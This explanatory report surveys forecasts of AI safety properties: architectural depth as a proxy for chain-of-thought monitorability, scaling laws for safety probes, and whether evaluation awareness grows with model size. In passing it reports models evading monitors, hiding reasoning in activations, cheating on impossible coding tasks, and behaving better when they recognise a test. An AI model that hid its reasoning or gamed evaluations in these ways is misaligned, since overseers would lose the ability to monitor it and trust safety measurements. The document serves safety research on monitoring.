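| Total | | | | 9 |

The network does 24 multiplications, but those within a layer happen at the same time and count as one step. Widening both hidden layers from four units to eight would raise the number of multiplications from 24 to 80, but the depth only from 9 to 11. The same is true of large models, so their depth grows much more slowly than their size.

The same counting gives these upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at the longest text it can handle:

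| Model | Layers | Depth at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the layers look back over only the last 512 tokens and cost 169 steps each. The other four look back over the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and cost 181 each. Reading the input and choosing the output token add 48 more:

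22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

Nearly all of these steps are single arithmetic operations, so a depth of 4,490 is useful mainly for comparing models, not as a count of the thoughts a model can have in a row. The 27B model has 27 times the parameters of the 1B model and 2.6 times the depth, which gives a scaling exponent of about 0.29. At that rate, a tenfold increase in parameters roughly doubles the depth.

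Counting by hand takes hours for each new architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does it in seconds, with results 27–29% higher than the hand counts for all four models. Because the error is so consistent, it hardly affects comparisons within that family, but comparisons between different designs are less reliable. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. The program gave 4,096 for an invented model of this kind and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but their invented model had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on much shorter texts.

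The newer Gemma 4 family shows the opposite pattern. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the same program: 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, but only 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters for every token. These are upper bounds, and one may be much looser than the other.

### A forecast for the next generation

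Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the user to decide which points are readable. They suggest asking what training pushed the model to put at a given point, or testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is written there, though this test needs a finished model.

Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, designed a measure called NLS depth that a developer can calculate before training. It counts a point as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, if it cannot output anything outside that original vocabulary, and if the developer has not modified it to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result, even if it leaves the reasoning garbled. This makes the advance calculation possible, but it also means that the measure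 misses a loss of readability that happens during training.

They also allow a gate to be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, so a single gate can multiply, add and apply a ReLU. This reduces the bound on depth for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. Using one method for an old model and the other for a new one could therefore make a comparison of their depths wrong by a factor of more than two. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend publishing the depth as a multiple of a known model's, with both calculated in the same way.

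For a standard transformer they give the approximation

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations each layer holds for a token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from the sums inside each layer, most of them over lists about as long as d and one over the whole text. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum text of 32,768 tokens. The formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, about 1% more than the detailed count.

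Now take a hypothetical model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text length of 2²⁰, or about a million tokens. Its successor has 126 layers and twice the width. The parameter count of a transformer grows roughly as L × d², so the successor is about five times larger. The two depths are

100 × (4 × 14 + 20 + 17) = 9,300

126 × (4 × 15 + 20 + 17) = 12,222.

The model with five times the parameters has 1.3 times the depth. Doubling the width added only four steps per layer, and the 26 extra layers added almost all the rest.

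The forecaster therefore most needs to know how the developer will split the fivefold increase between width and layers. Putting it all into width would give a depth of 10,100, a rise of 9%, while putting it all into layers would give 46,500, five times the original. Text length hardly matters, since doubling it adds one step per layer, or about 1%.

An outsider who doesn't know the split can use the trend among published models. In an appendix, Sheffield and colleagues make a short Fermi estimate of how fast depth will grow. Across open models, depth has risen roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. A well-known result on efficient training says that this number should grow as the square root of training compute, so depth should grow as the eighth root of compute. Training compute for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which gives

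5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

times the depth each year, or a doubling every three to four years.

The answer is not very sensitive to the inputs. If compute grew tenfold a year instead of fivefold, depth would grow by a factor of 1.33 a year. If developers instead put more of the growth into layers, so that depth rose as the square root of parameters, it would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year. The trend also fits the hypothetical pair reasonably well. Five times the parameters implies 25 times the compute, or two years of growth, over which the trend gives a 1.5× increase in depth, compared with 1.3× from the formula. The forecast may be a little high, because Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has not risen significantly in recent years.

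Some models are far from the trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long series of small adjustments that keep certain numbers in balance. Each series adds 100 steps, which makes 12,200 across the model, but it works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues say that counting these steps as depth is a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, which replaces part of the usual attention mechanism with one that carries a running summary of the text in its activations. Kimi-K3's extra depth is still small compared with what some other designs would add.

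### Designs that break the trend

The slow growth depends on the model returning to readable text after every pass. Some proposed designs don't do this, so their depth is no longer that of a single pass.

| Design | What the model carries forward | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | ordinary tokens | one pass |
| Looped transformer | activations, sent through the same layers k times before each token | k × one pass |
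| Latent reasoning | activations in place of written tokens, for m steps | m × one pass |
| Abstract chain of thought | new tokens with no human meaning, for m steps | m × one pass |
| Opaque memory | activations saved from one use to the next | no fixed limit |

If the developer of the 12,222-step model lets it reason in activations for 1,000 steps before it answers, its depth becomes 12.2 million. Ordinary scaling, at 1.22 times a year, would take about 34 years to increase depth that much. A forecaster who extended the trend would predict the model's growth about right but underestimate its depth by a factor of a thousand.

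Visible text does not rule this out, because a model can write normal sentences while also passing activations forward, and the longest path then runs through the activations. A looped transformer that runs its 60 layers twice is only about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers. But in one variant, the loops share stored results between different depths, and according to Sheffield and colleagues, the depth of that variant grows with every token the model writes. A forecaster therefore learns very little from hearing that a new model "uses loops" without also knowing the number of loops and what passes between them.

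It is also unclear how likely such designs are. Engels and colleagues note that turning each step of reasoning into a token discards a lot of information, which is a reason to switch to reasoning in activations. They also note that models already reason well in natural language because they learned from so much of it, and that getting them to reason better in another form would probably take a lot of training.

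### One model, two depths

Estimates made from a model's architecture can depend heavily on what we count as readable, as Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows. Most language models write one token at a time, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens.

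People can't read those lists directly. If the lists count as unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 steps, and Engels and colleagues get a depth of at most 608,016. That is 28.6 times the figure for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If the lists count as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's figure. The higher figure is a worst case because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. With that many steps, it would be roughly 7 to 10 times as deep as Gemma 4 if the lists count as unreadable.

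To find out which figure was more accurate, Engels and colleagues removed every token from each position's list except those to which the model gave a probability above 3%. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall, so it didn't seem to depend on the rest of the lists. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% were the token that ended up at that position, one that ended up nearby, or a word of similar meaning. Most of what DiffusionGemma passes forward is therefore a set of guesses at its final text.

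A few examples were less reassuring. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who saw only the finished text would miss a step the model had needed.

Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as deep, because its training never tied the lists of numbers to anything a person could read. They welcome the evidence that people can often decode such lists, but expect decoding to work less well as models grow. The evidence for 1.1× came from experiments on the finished model, so before training, a forecaster's only cautious estimate would have been 28.6×.

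### How depth compares with measured monitorability

Monitorability, unlike depth, has to be measured on the finished model, and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) introduced a widely used set of tests for this. As Engels and colleagues describe them, there are three kinds:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint. If the change affects the model's behaviour, a monitor has to work out from the model's output that it did.
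- In a process test, they set a problem that has only a few possible routes to the answer, for example by way of a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence of the route the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, something about the result is known in advance. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to spot this.

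On these tests DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4. A forecast based on the 28.6× figure would probably have predicted a large drop, whereas the 1.1× figure fits the result. The comparison is incomplete, because several of the intervention tests were unusable when at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change. The third kind of test gave no result because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one set of tasks available. DiffusionGemma also writes long answers one block at a time, so much of its reasoning passed through finished text, as an ordinary model's does.

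*Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. This suggests that depth could make a model harder to monitor, because a deeper model may do more in each pass and write fewer steps, leaving the monitor less to read. However, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, even though it wrote less on every test.

GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. OpenAI found it less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and says that Astra scored lower than Sol for most output lengths. Shorter reasoning therefore can't fully explain the decrease.

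A change of architecture was an obvious possible cause. In the week of the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth". According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), this means that part of the reasoning never appears in natural language. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, considers this misleading if the method is a looped transformer, which reuses layers. This adds hidden computation before each token, but ordinary layers do too, and he argues that a larger model would have the same effect.

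OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). That rules out the thousandfold increases that latent reasoning could bring. A twofold increase is also about what ordinary scaling would have produced, since depth growing 1.22 times a year would have doubled in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra.

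But Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, while OpenAI compared Astra's monitorability with Sol's. To connect the two comparisons, we would need to know Sol's depth, which OpenAI has not published. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. But Sol may already have been as deep as Astra. In that case, depth explains none of the drop in monitorability, and something else caused it, perhaps a change in the training recipe. Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear, and that the public evidence is consistent with depth being a significant part of it.

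Tests of what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning don't show whether it has extra depth either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 such tests assembled by an earlier study, *Think Fast*. Astra scored at least 98% on 10, while the older GPT-5.5 had reached the top of the scale on only 4. Astra can evidently do more without written reasoning, but either extra depth or better use of the same depth could explain that. Developers can train a model to do in a single pass what it used to write out in several steps, and Sheffield and colleagues note that this leaves the depth unchanged.

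Depth may still be a useful proxy, but these two cases show that it can't replace a measurement of monitorability. DiffusionGemma's depth looked 28.6 times higher, but its monitorability hardly changed. Astra's monitorability fell substantially, while its depth may have increased threefold or not at all. A model's architecture allows it to write down reasoning that it could have kept hidden, as DiffusionGemma largely seems to do, or to stop mentioning things that it used to write down.

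Depth should be more informative about tasks that need long chains of reasoning, since a shallow model can't do them without writing out its reasoning, however it was trained. OpenAI's findings are compatible with this. Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. A stricter test would be to give the same training to models that differ only in depth and see whether monitorability falls as depth rises. The comparisons involving DiffusionGemma and Astra fall far short of this, because both models differ from their counterparts in training as well as in architecture.

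If the planned model is 1.3 times as deep as the last one, a forecaster can learn little from the calculation about how monitorable it will be, and recent measurements are a better starting point. Those measurements may be a poor guide if the model is 30 or 1,000 times as deep.

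## How well do small models predict the next larger one?

For most safety properties, a forecaster has to measure smaller models and extend the trend. Safety probes are a good test of this approach because researchers have measured them on many models under the same conditions. A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's internal activations for something such as a harmful request. It adds almost no computation, so a developer can use one to check every message. But each new model needs its own probe, and the developer doesn't know how well it will work until it has been trained.

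In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested whether a developer can predict a probe's error from the size of the model and the number of labelled examples used to train the probe.

### Making the test hard enough

Most public safety datasets are too easy for this purpose. On 14 of them, Wu and Wei found that a classifier based only on which words appeared separated harmful from harmless examples with an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of those datasets, a probe reached 0.90 after training on 32 examples, which left little improvement to measure.

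They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are two examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For instance, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, but replacing "Army" with "Marine Corps" makes it false. In another dataset, a user asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and in the harmless version the user asks about stage money. The other four datasets cover agreement with a user's false claim, violations of a content policy, harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts, and harmful requests hidden in material that an AI agent reads.

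The study used 20 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. The models come from five families, and the largest family, Qwen2.5, has seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Wu and Wei trained probes on ten amounts of data, from 32 labels to a million, and repeated each run three times. They compared a simple probe that reads one layer at the last token with a larger one, CC++, that reads every layer at every token.

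Here, a probe's error is 1 − AUROC, so an error of 0.06 means that the probe scores the negative example above the positive one in about 6 of every 100 pairs.

### Two laws for probe error

With a million labels, the CC++ probe for judging truth had an error of 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 on the largest. The errors of all seven models lie close to a power law,

E(N) = AN^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A is 0.15, the predicted error at 1 billion parameters, and α is 0.22. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.6. No model is more than 0.012 from the line.

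With fewer labels the error is higher, and a second law describes how it falls as the number of labels D grows:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

The first term, E(N), is the floor, the lowest error a probe on that model can reach. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, so training can remove at most 0.5 − E(N). The final fraction is the share of that difference left after D labels. It starts at 1 with no labels, drops to one half when D√N equals B, and approaches 0 as labels accumulate. For truth judgement on Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400, so a probe on a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 3,400 labels to get halfway from 0.5 to its floor, and a probe on a model with 4 billion needs about 1,700.

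Take Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and 10,000 labels. The size law gives a floor of 0.096, and the share left is 3,400 ÷ (3,400 + 10,000 × 2.76), or 0.11. The predicted error is

0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11 = 0.14.

The measured error was higher, between 0.15 and 0.20. The label law is generally less accurate than the size law, with a typical miss of 0.03 and a worst miss of 0.115 on this task. One reason is that larger models don't always need fewer labels. The 32B model needed about 4,700 labels to reach an error of 0.20, while the 14B model needed only 2,100.

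### Predicting a 72B model on an envelope

The quickest forecast uses two small models and a straight line on logarithmic axes. The 0.5B model has an error of 0.18. The fitted law puts the 1.5B model at 0.134, about 0.74 times as much, for a threefold increase in size. Going from 1.5B to 72B takes 3.37 more steps of the same ratio, so the estimate for the 72B model is

0.134 × 0.74^3.37 = 0.05,

close to the measured 0.056.

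This isn't an independent forecast, because the law that gives the 0.134 was fitted to all seven models. The forecast is also sensitive to the 1.5B model's measured error, which could differ from the law by up to 0.012 and so be between 0.122 and 0.146. An error of 0.122 leads to a forecast of 0.033 for the 72B model, and an error of 0.146 leads to 0.072. An uncertainty of 9% in either direction for the 1.5B model therefore produces forecasts that differ by more than a factor of two.

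Other pairs of neighbouring models would have done much worse. Across the six neighbouring pairs in the Qwen2.5 family, α ranges from −0.08, where each doubling raises the error by 6%, to 0.57, where each doubling cuts it by a third. Sets of three neighbouring sizes give 0.10 to 0.28, and sets of four give 0.17 to 0.25. The slope settles once the largest model in the fit is about ten times the size of the smallest, which is a useful minimum range for extrapolation.

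Wu and Wei also tested the size law at long range by fitting it to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models and predicting the four larger ones, for eleven combinations of task and probe. The table compares these predictions with a forecast of no change from the 3B model.

| Model predicted | Size relative to 3B | Law within 0.02 | "No change" within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.5× | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
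| 14B | 4.8× | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 32B | 11× | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 72B | 24× | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

For the nearest model, the law did no better than assuming that nothing would change, but it was far more useful for models further away in size. When fitted to three models, it put 15 of 22 predictions for the two largest models within 0.02. A line through only the 1.5B and 3B models did nearly as well, with 13 of 22. The choice of axes mattered much more, since a straight line through the same three models got only 3 of 22 within 0.02 when the error was on an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one.

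### How good is "within 0.02"?

In the main held-out test, Wu and Wei fitted the law to the smallest three or more models in a family and used it to predict the error of the next larger one. Repeating this for both probes, all six tasks and the three families with enough sizes gave 72 predictions. The predicted error was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

These figures sound better than they are, because the errors being predicted are small. A miss of 0.02 is about a third of the 72B model's error of 0.056, and a miss of 0.05 is nearly all of it. The tolerance is also larger than the change being forecast. On truth judgement, the law predicts that the error will fall by only about 0.011 between the 32B and 72B models, so a forecast of no change could easily land within 0.02.

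Wu and Wei's comparison of relative errors is more informative. The law's median miss was 19% of the measured error, against 26% for a forecast of no change. The law came within 25% of the measured value in 52 of the 72 cases, and the no-change forecast did so in 35. That is a difference of 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 39. The law therefore helps, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, partly because the 72 predictions reuse many of the same models.

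Predictions of the whole learning curve, from 32 labels to a million, were less accurate, with only 47% within 0.02. Wu and Wei had also chosen the shape of the label law by looking at all seven Qwen2.5 models, so its test on the larger ones wasn't fully independent.

Forecasts this rough can still be good enough for some decisions. The simple probe usually works better with few labels and CC++ with many. Laws fitted to the models up to 14B predicted that the two would be equally good on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100. Across 200 randomly chosen cases, following the laws led to the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time, compared with 68% for a fixed rule of switching to CC++ at 10,000 labels. When the laws led to the wrong choice, the error rose by only 0.006 on average, because the two probes tend to be nearly equal where the choice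 is hard.

### An exponent can't be borrowed

All five families follow the size law on truth judgement, but with very different slopes:

| Family | Sizes measured | α | Error after doubling | Error after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.405 | × 0.76 | × 0.39 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.335 | × 0.79 | × 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | × 0.61 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.174 | × 0.89 | × 0.67 |
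| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.104 | × 0.93 | × 0.79 |

Suppose a developer's current model has a probe error of 0.10 and the next will be ten times larger. The Ministral-3 slope gives a forecast of 0.079, and the Qwen3.5 slope gives 0.039. Some of the spread between families may come from the narrow range of model sizes in the smaller ones. The OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 slopes are within the range that similarly narrow sets of Qwen2.5 models produce, but the Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 slopes are outside it.

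Slopes also differ between tasks. For Qwen2.5, a doubling multiplies the error by 0.75 on harmful requests but by 0.89 on policy violations.

An exponent may not carry over even between generations of models from the same developer, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5. At 0.8 billion parameters, the two families' fitted laws nearly agree, giving errors of 0.154 for Qwen2.5 and 0.146 for Qwen3.5. At 9 billion, they give 0.091 and 0.055. A forecaster who checked the Qwen2.5 law against the smallest Qwen3.5 model would have had little reason to doubt it, and would then have overestimated the 9B model's error by about two thirds.

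The held-out test only covers larger models within a generation, so to forecast the next generation, a developer would need to train several small models with the new recipe and fit the law again. Someone outside the company can't do that and should use a range of exponents instead. For truth judgement, the exponents for the five families range from about 0.10 to 0.41, or roughly 0.25 ± 0.15, which changes a tenfold extrapolation by a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

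### Finished models and messier data

A deployed monitor reads a model that has been further trained as an assistant, which changes the constants in the laws. Wu and Wei trained the simple probe on all seven Qwen2.5 assistant models, using up to 100,000 labels from the truth dataset. At 100,000 labels, the error was between 0.60 and 0.87 times that of the matching base model. The laws fitted to base models overestimated the error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. When Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the assistant models instead, it predicted the error at the next size to within 0.02 in all four cases. The law seems to keep its shape after the extra training, though this was tested on only one task with one probe.

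Parameter count is an awkward proxy for mixture-of-experts models. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. The family's scaling law for the simple probe predicts an error of 0.028 from the total count and 0.089 from the count used per token, but neither is close to the measured error of 0.044. Parameter count also leaves out how long a model has trained. The probe error on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released model, with no change in size.

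No model in the study is larger than 72B. The size law sets no lower limit on the error, so it predicts that the error will keep falling towards zero as models grow. Wrong labels would stop this fall at some point. A check of the harmful-request data found questionable labels in about 5% of pairs, and Wu and Wei kept those pairs in.

The larger concern is that minimal pairs are much tidier than real conversations. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four Gemma 3 models, from 1B to 27B, to tell honest answers from answers given under an instruction to lie. On clean test data, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. When the models answered in unusual styles, such as pirate talk or Shakespearean English, the probes did worse on larger models, and at 27B they were no better than guessing.

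Kumar then added four of the eight styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC recovered to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model, so the apparent decline with size had come from the probes' narrow training data. A forecaster who extended the trend on clean data would have missed the failure on unusual styles. Extending the trend on those styles would have led them to conclude that larger models were becoming impossible to monitor.

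It also isn't certain what these probes detect. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes separated these from honest answers as well as they did the real lies, so they may have been detecting the instruction rather than the deception. Wu and Wei's pairs largely avoid this shortcut because both examples share the same surrounding text. But their results only predict how a probe will score on more pairs of the same kind, and a developer would have to measure its performance on real traffic separately.

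### How often do such trends hold?

The probe laws look unusually regular compared with "downstream" scaling laws in general, which predict how well a model will do on actual tasks. Task performance often doesn't change smoothly as models grow, even though pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, usually does.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend. Small differences in method could change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean scaling law in another's, partly because the groups set up the test differently.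 A scaling law proposed for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, also later failed to replicate.

A more optimistic result came from a group at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained their own models and fitted

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the share of correct answers and C is the training compute. They predicted models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, and on twelve benchmarks the average miss was 2 percentage points. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in a consistent way, adjusted multiple-choice scores for guessing, and fitted the law only to runs that beat guessing by at least 5 points. These choices remove several of the causes of irregular trends,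 but they also mean that the method can't be used until small models have started to succeed.

A small error in predicting a model's accuracy can be a large error relative to its failure rate, which is usually what matters for safety. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, predictions were off by an average of 3 percentage points on a score of about 80%. This error is under 4% of the score but about 15% of the failure rate.

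Fitting a more flexible curve may help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to extrapolate from the past results of open models. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves. Training the small models carefully may also help. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws in the pretraining loss of models with as few as 4 million parameters. They found an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of settings such as the learning rate at each model size, but saw none when they tried only 4. An irregular trend may therefore mean only that some of the small models were badly tuned. They also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the law is real.

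A remaining problem is tests on which every small model scores zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make these tests easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and measure how accuracy rises with the amount of help. Adding help raises accuracy in much the same way as using a larger model, so they can fit one curve to both and use it to predict how accurate a large model will be with no help.

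For one series of models, this method was fitted to models with at most a thousandth of the target model's training compute. Its forecast of the target's score on a set of school mathematics problems was within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, whereas an ordinary scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

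Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that developers could use this to forecast dangerous capabilities that current models don't yet have. It is less clear how this would work for propensities. If a model never sabotages its tasks, a researcher can push it towards sabotage with increasingly strong prompts, but nobody has shown that the results would predict what a larger model does without those prompts.

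## Does evaluation awareness grow predictably with model size?

Evaluation awareness can distort the measurements of other safety properties, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves on 4% of real tasks but on only 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the tasks in a safety test, the test gives a misbehaviour rate of

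0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.2%.

If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 90% of the tasks as tests, the measured rate falls to 1.3%. A forecaster who extended this trend would predict further gains in safety, even though only the share of tasks recognised as tests had changed.

Evaluators already have to deal with evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work at OpenAI in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from that awareness. Conversely, a model that realises it is in a simulation may behave worse than usual because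 nothing it does there has consequences.

In 2025 a group of researchers claimed that evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size. If they are right, developers could at least allow for it in advance.

### Looking inside the model, or asking it

The 2025 claim is based on probes. Researchers start with about 200 pairs of short prompts, in which one version suggests a test and the other suggests ordinary use. They record the model's activations on each prompt, average them for each version, and subtract the ordinary-use average from the test average. The result is a direction that should point from "use" towards "test".

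They then run the model on 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from ordinary use, and score each prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. They use a separate probe for each layer and report the highest AUROC.

The other method, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to show the model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls this prompted awareness, and distinguishes it from unprompted awareness, where a model mentions without being asked that it may be in a test.

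These methods measure different things. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and a model that answers correctly when asked might never have considered the question unprompted.

### The proposed power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported probe results for 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models came from four families: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS. For each model they took the distance between the best probe's AUROC and 0.5, the score for guessing, and they found that this distance grew with size as a power law:

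|AUROC − 0.5| = aN^b.

They concluded that size matters more than family and that the law could be used to forecast larger models. However, their evidence is a plot with a smoothed trend line. The main text gives no values for a and b and reports no test on a held-out model.

They also left out a fifth family, Qwen. The smaller Qwen models had unusually strong signals, mostly in late layers, and awareness did not rise with size. Chaudhary and colleagues thought this might be because Qwen models had seen some test material during training, as earlier studies had reported. They may be right, but they decided to exclude Qwen after seeing that it didn't fit the trend. The abstract in their forum post, *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, still describes a plan to study Qwen and Llama. Leaving out a family that breaks the trend makes the trend look more regular.

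Manek (2026) added Qwen back to the analysis in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. He used the same kind of probe and the same 400 prompts on 11 models, and also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test.

| Model | Best probe's AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
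| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 51.5% |

The Qwen scores rise, fall and rise again as the models get larger, and a 64-fold increase in size raises the AUROC by only 0.019. The Gemma 2 scores fall steadily. A model with 1 billion parameters has the highest score of any model, but it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the direct questions.

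With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.05 from sampling alone, so the gap between Qwen 14B and 32B is too small to distinguish from noise. The drops of 0.10 between Qwen 3B and 7B and 0.17 for Gemma are probably too large to be chance.

The earlier evidence of contamination in Qwen came from mathematics benchmarks, so Manek also checked for contamination on the SAD prompts. He gave each model the first 60% of a SAD question and compared its continuation with the real ending. The overlap was low for all 11 models, at 0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen's was no higher than the others'. The SAD prompts were also harder for every model to predict than a matched set of similar prompts, which is the opposite of what memorisation would cause. Qwen's training data may still have included a lot about AI testing in general, but Qwen doesn't seem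 to have memorised this test.

These results rule out a law that holds for every model family. Manek tested none of the models that Chaudhary and colleagues studied, so the results don't show that their measurements of those four families were wrong.

### How large would a model have to be to match a person?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study that relied mainly on direct questions. The researchers showed 500 chat conversations to 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and asked whether each conversation came from a test. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer performed close to chance, and the best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714. Human annotators in an earlier study scored 0.819.

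Across the 37 models, AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. That is enough for a Fermi estimate of the size at which an open model would match the human annotators:

(0.819 − 0.714) ÷ 0.07 = 1.5 factors of ten

14 billion × 10^1.5 ≈ 440 billion parameters.

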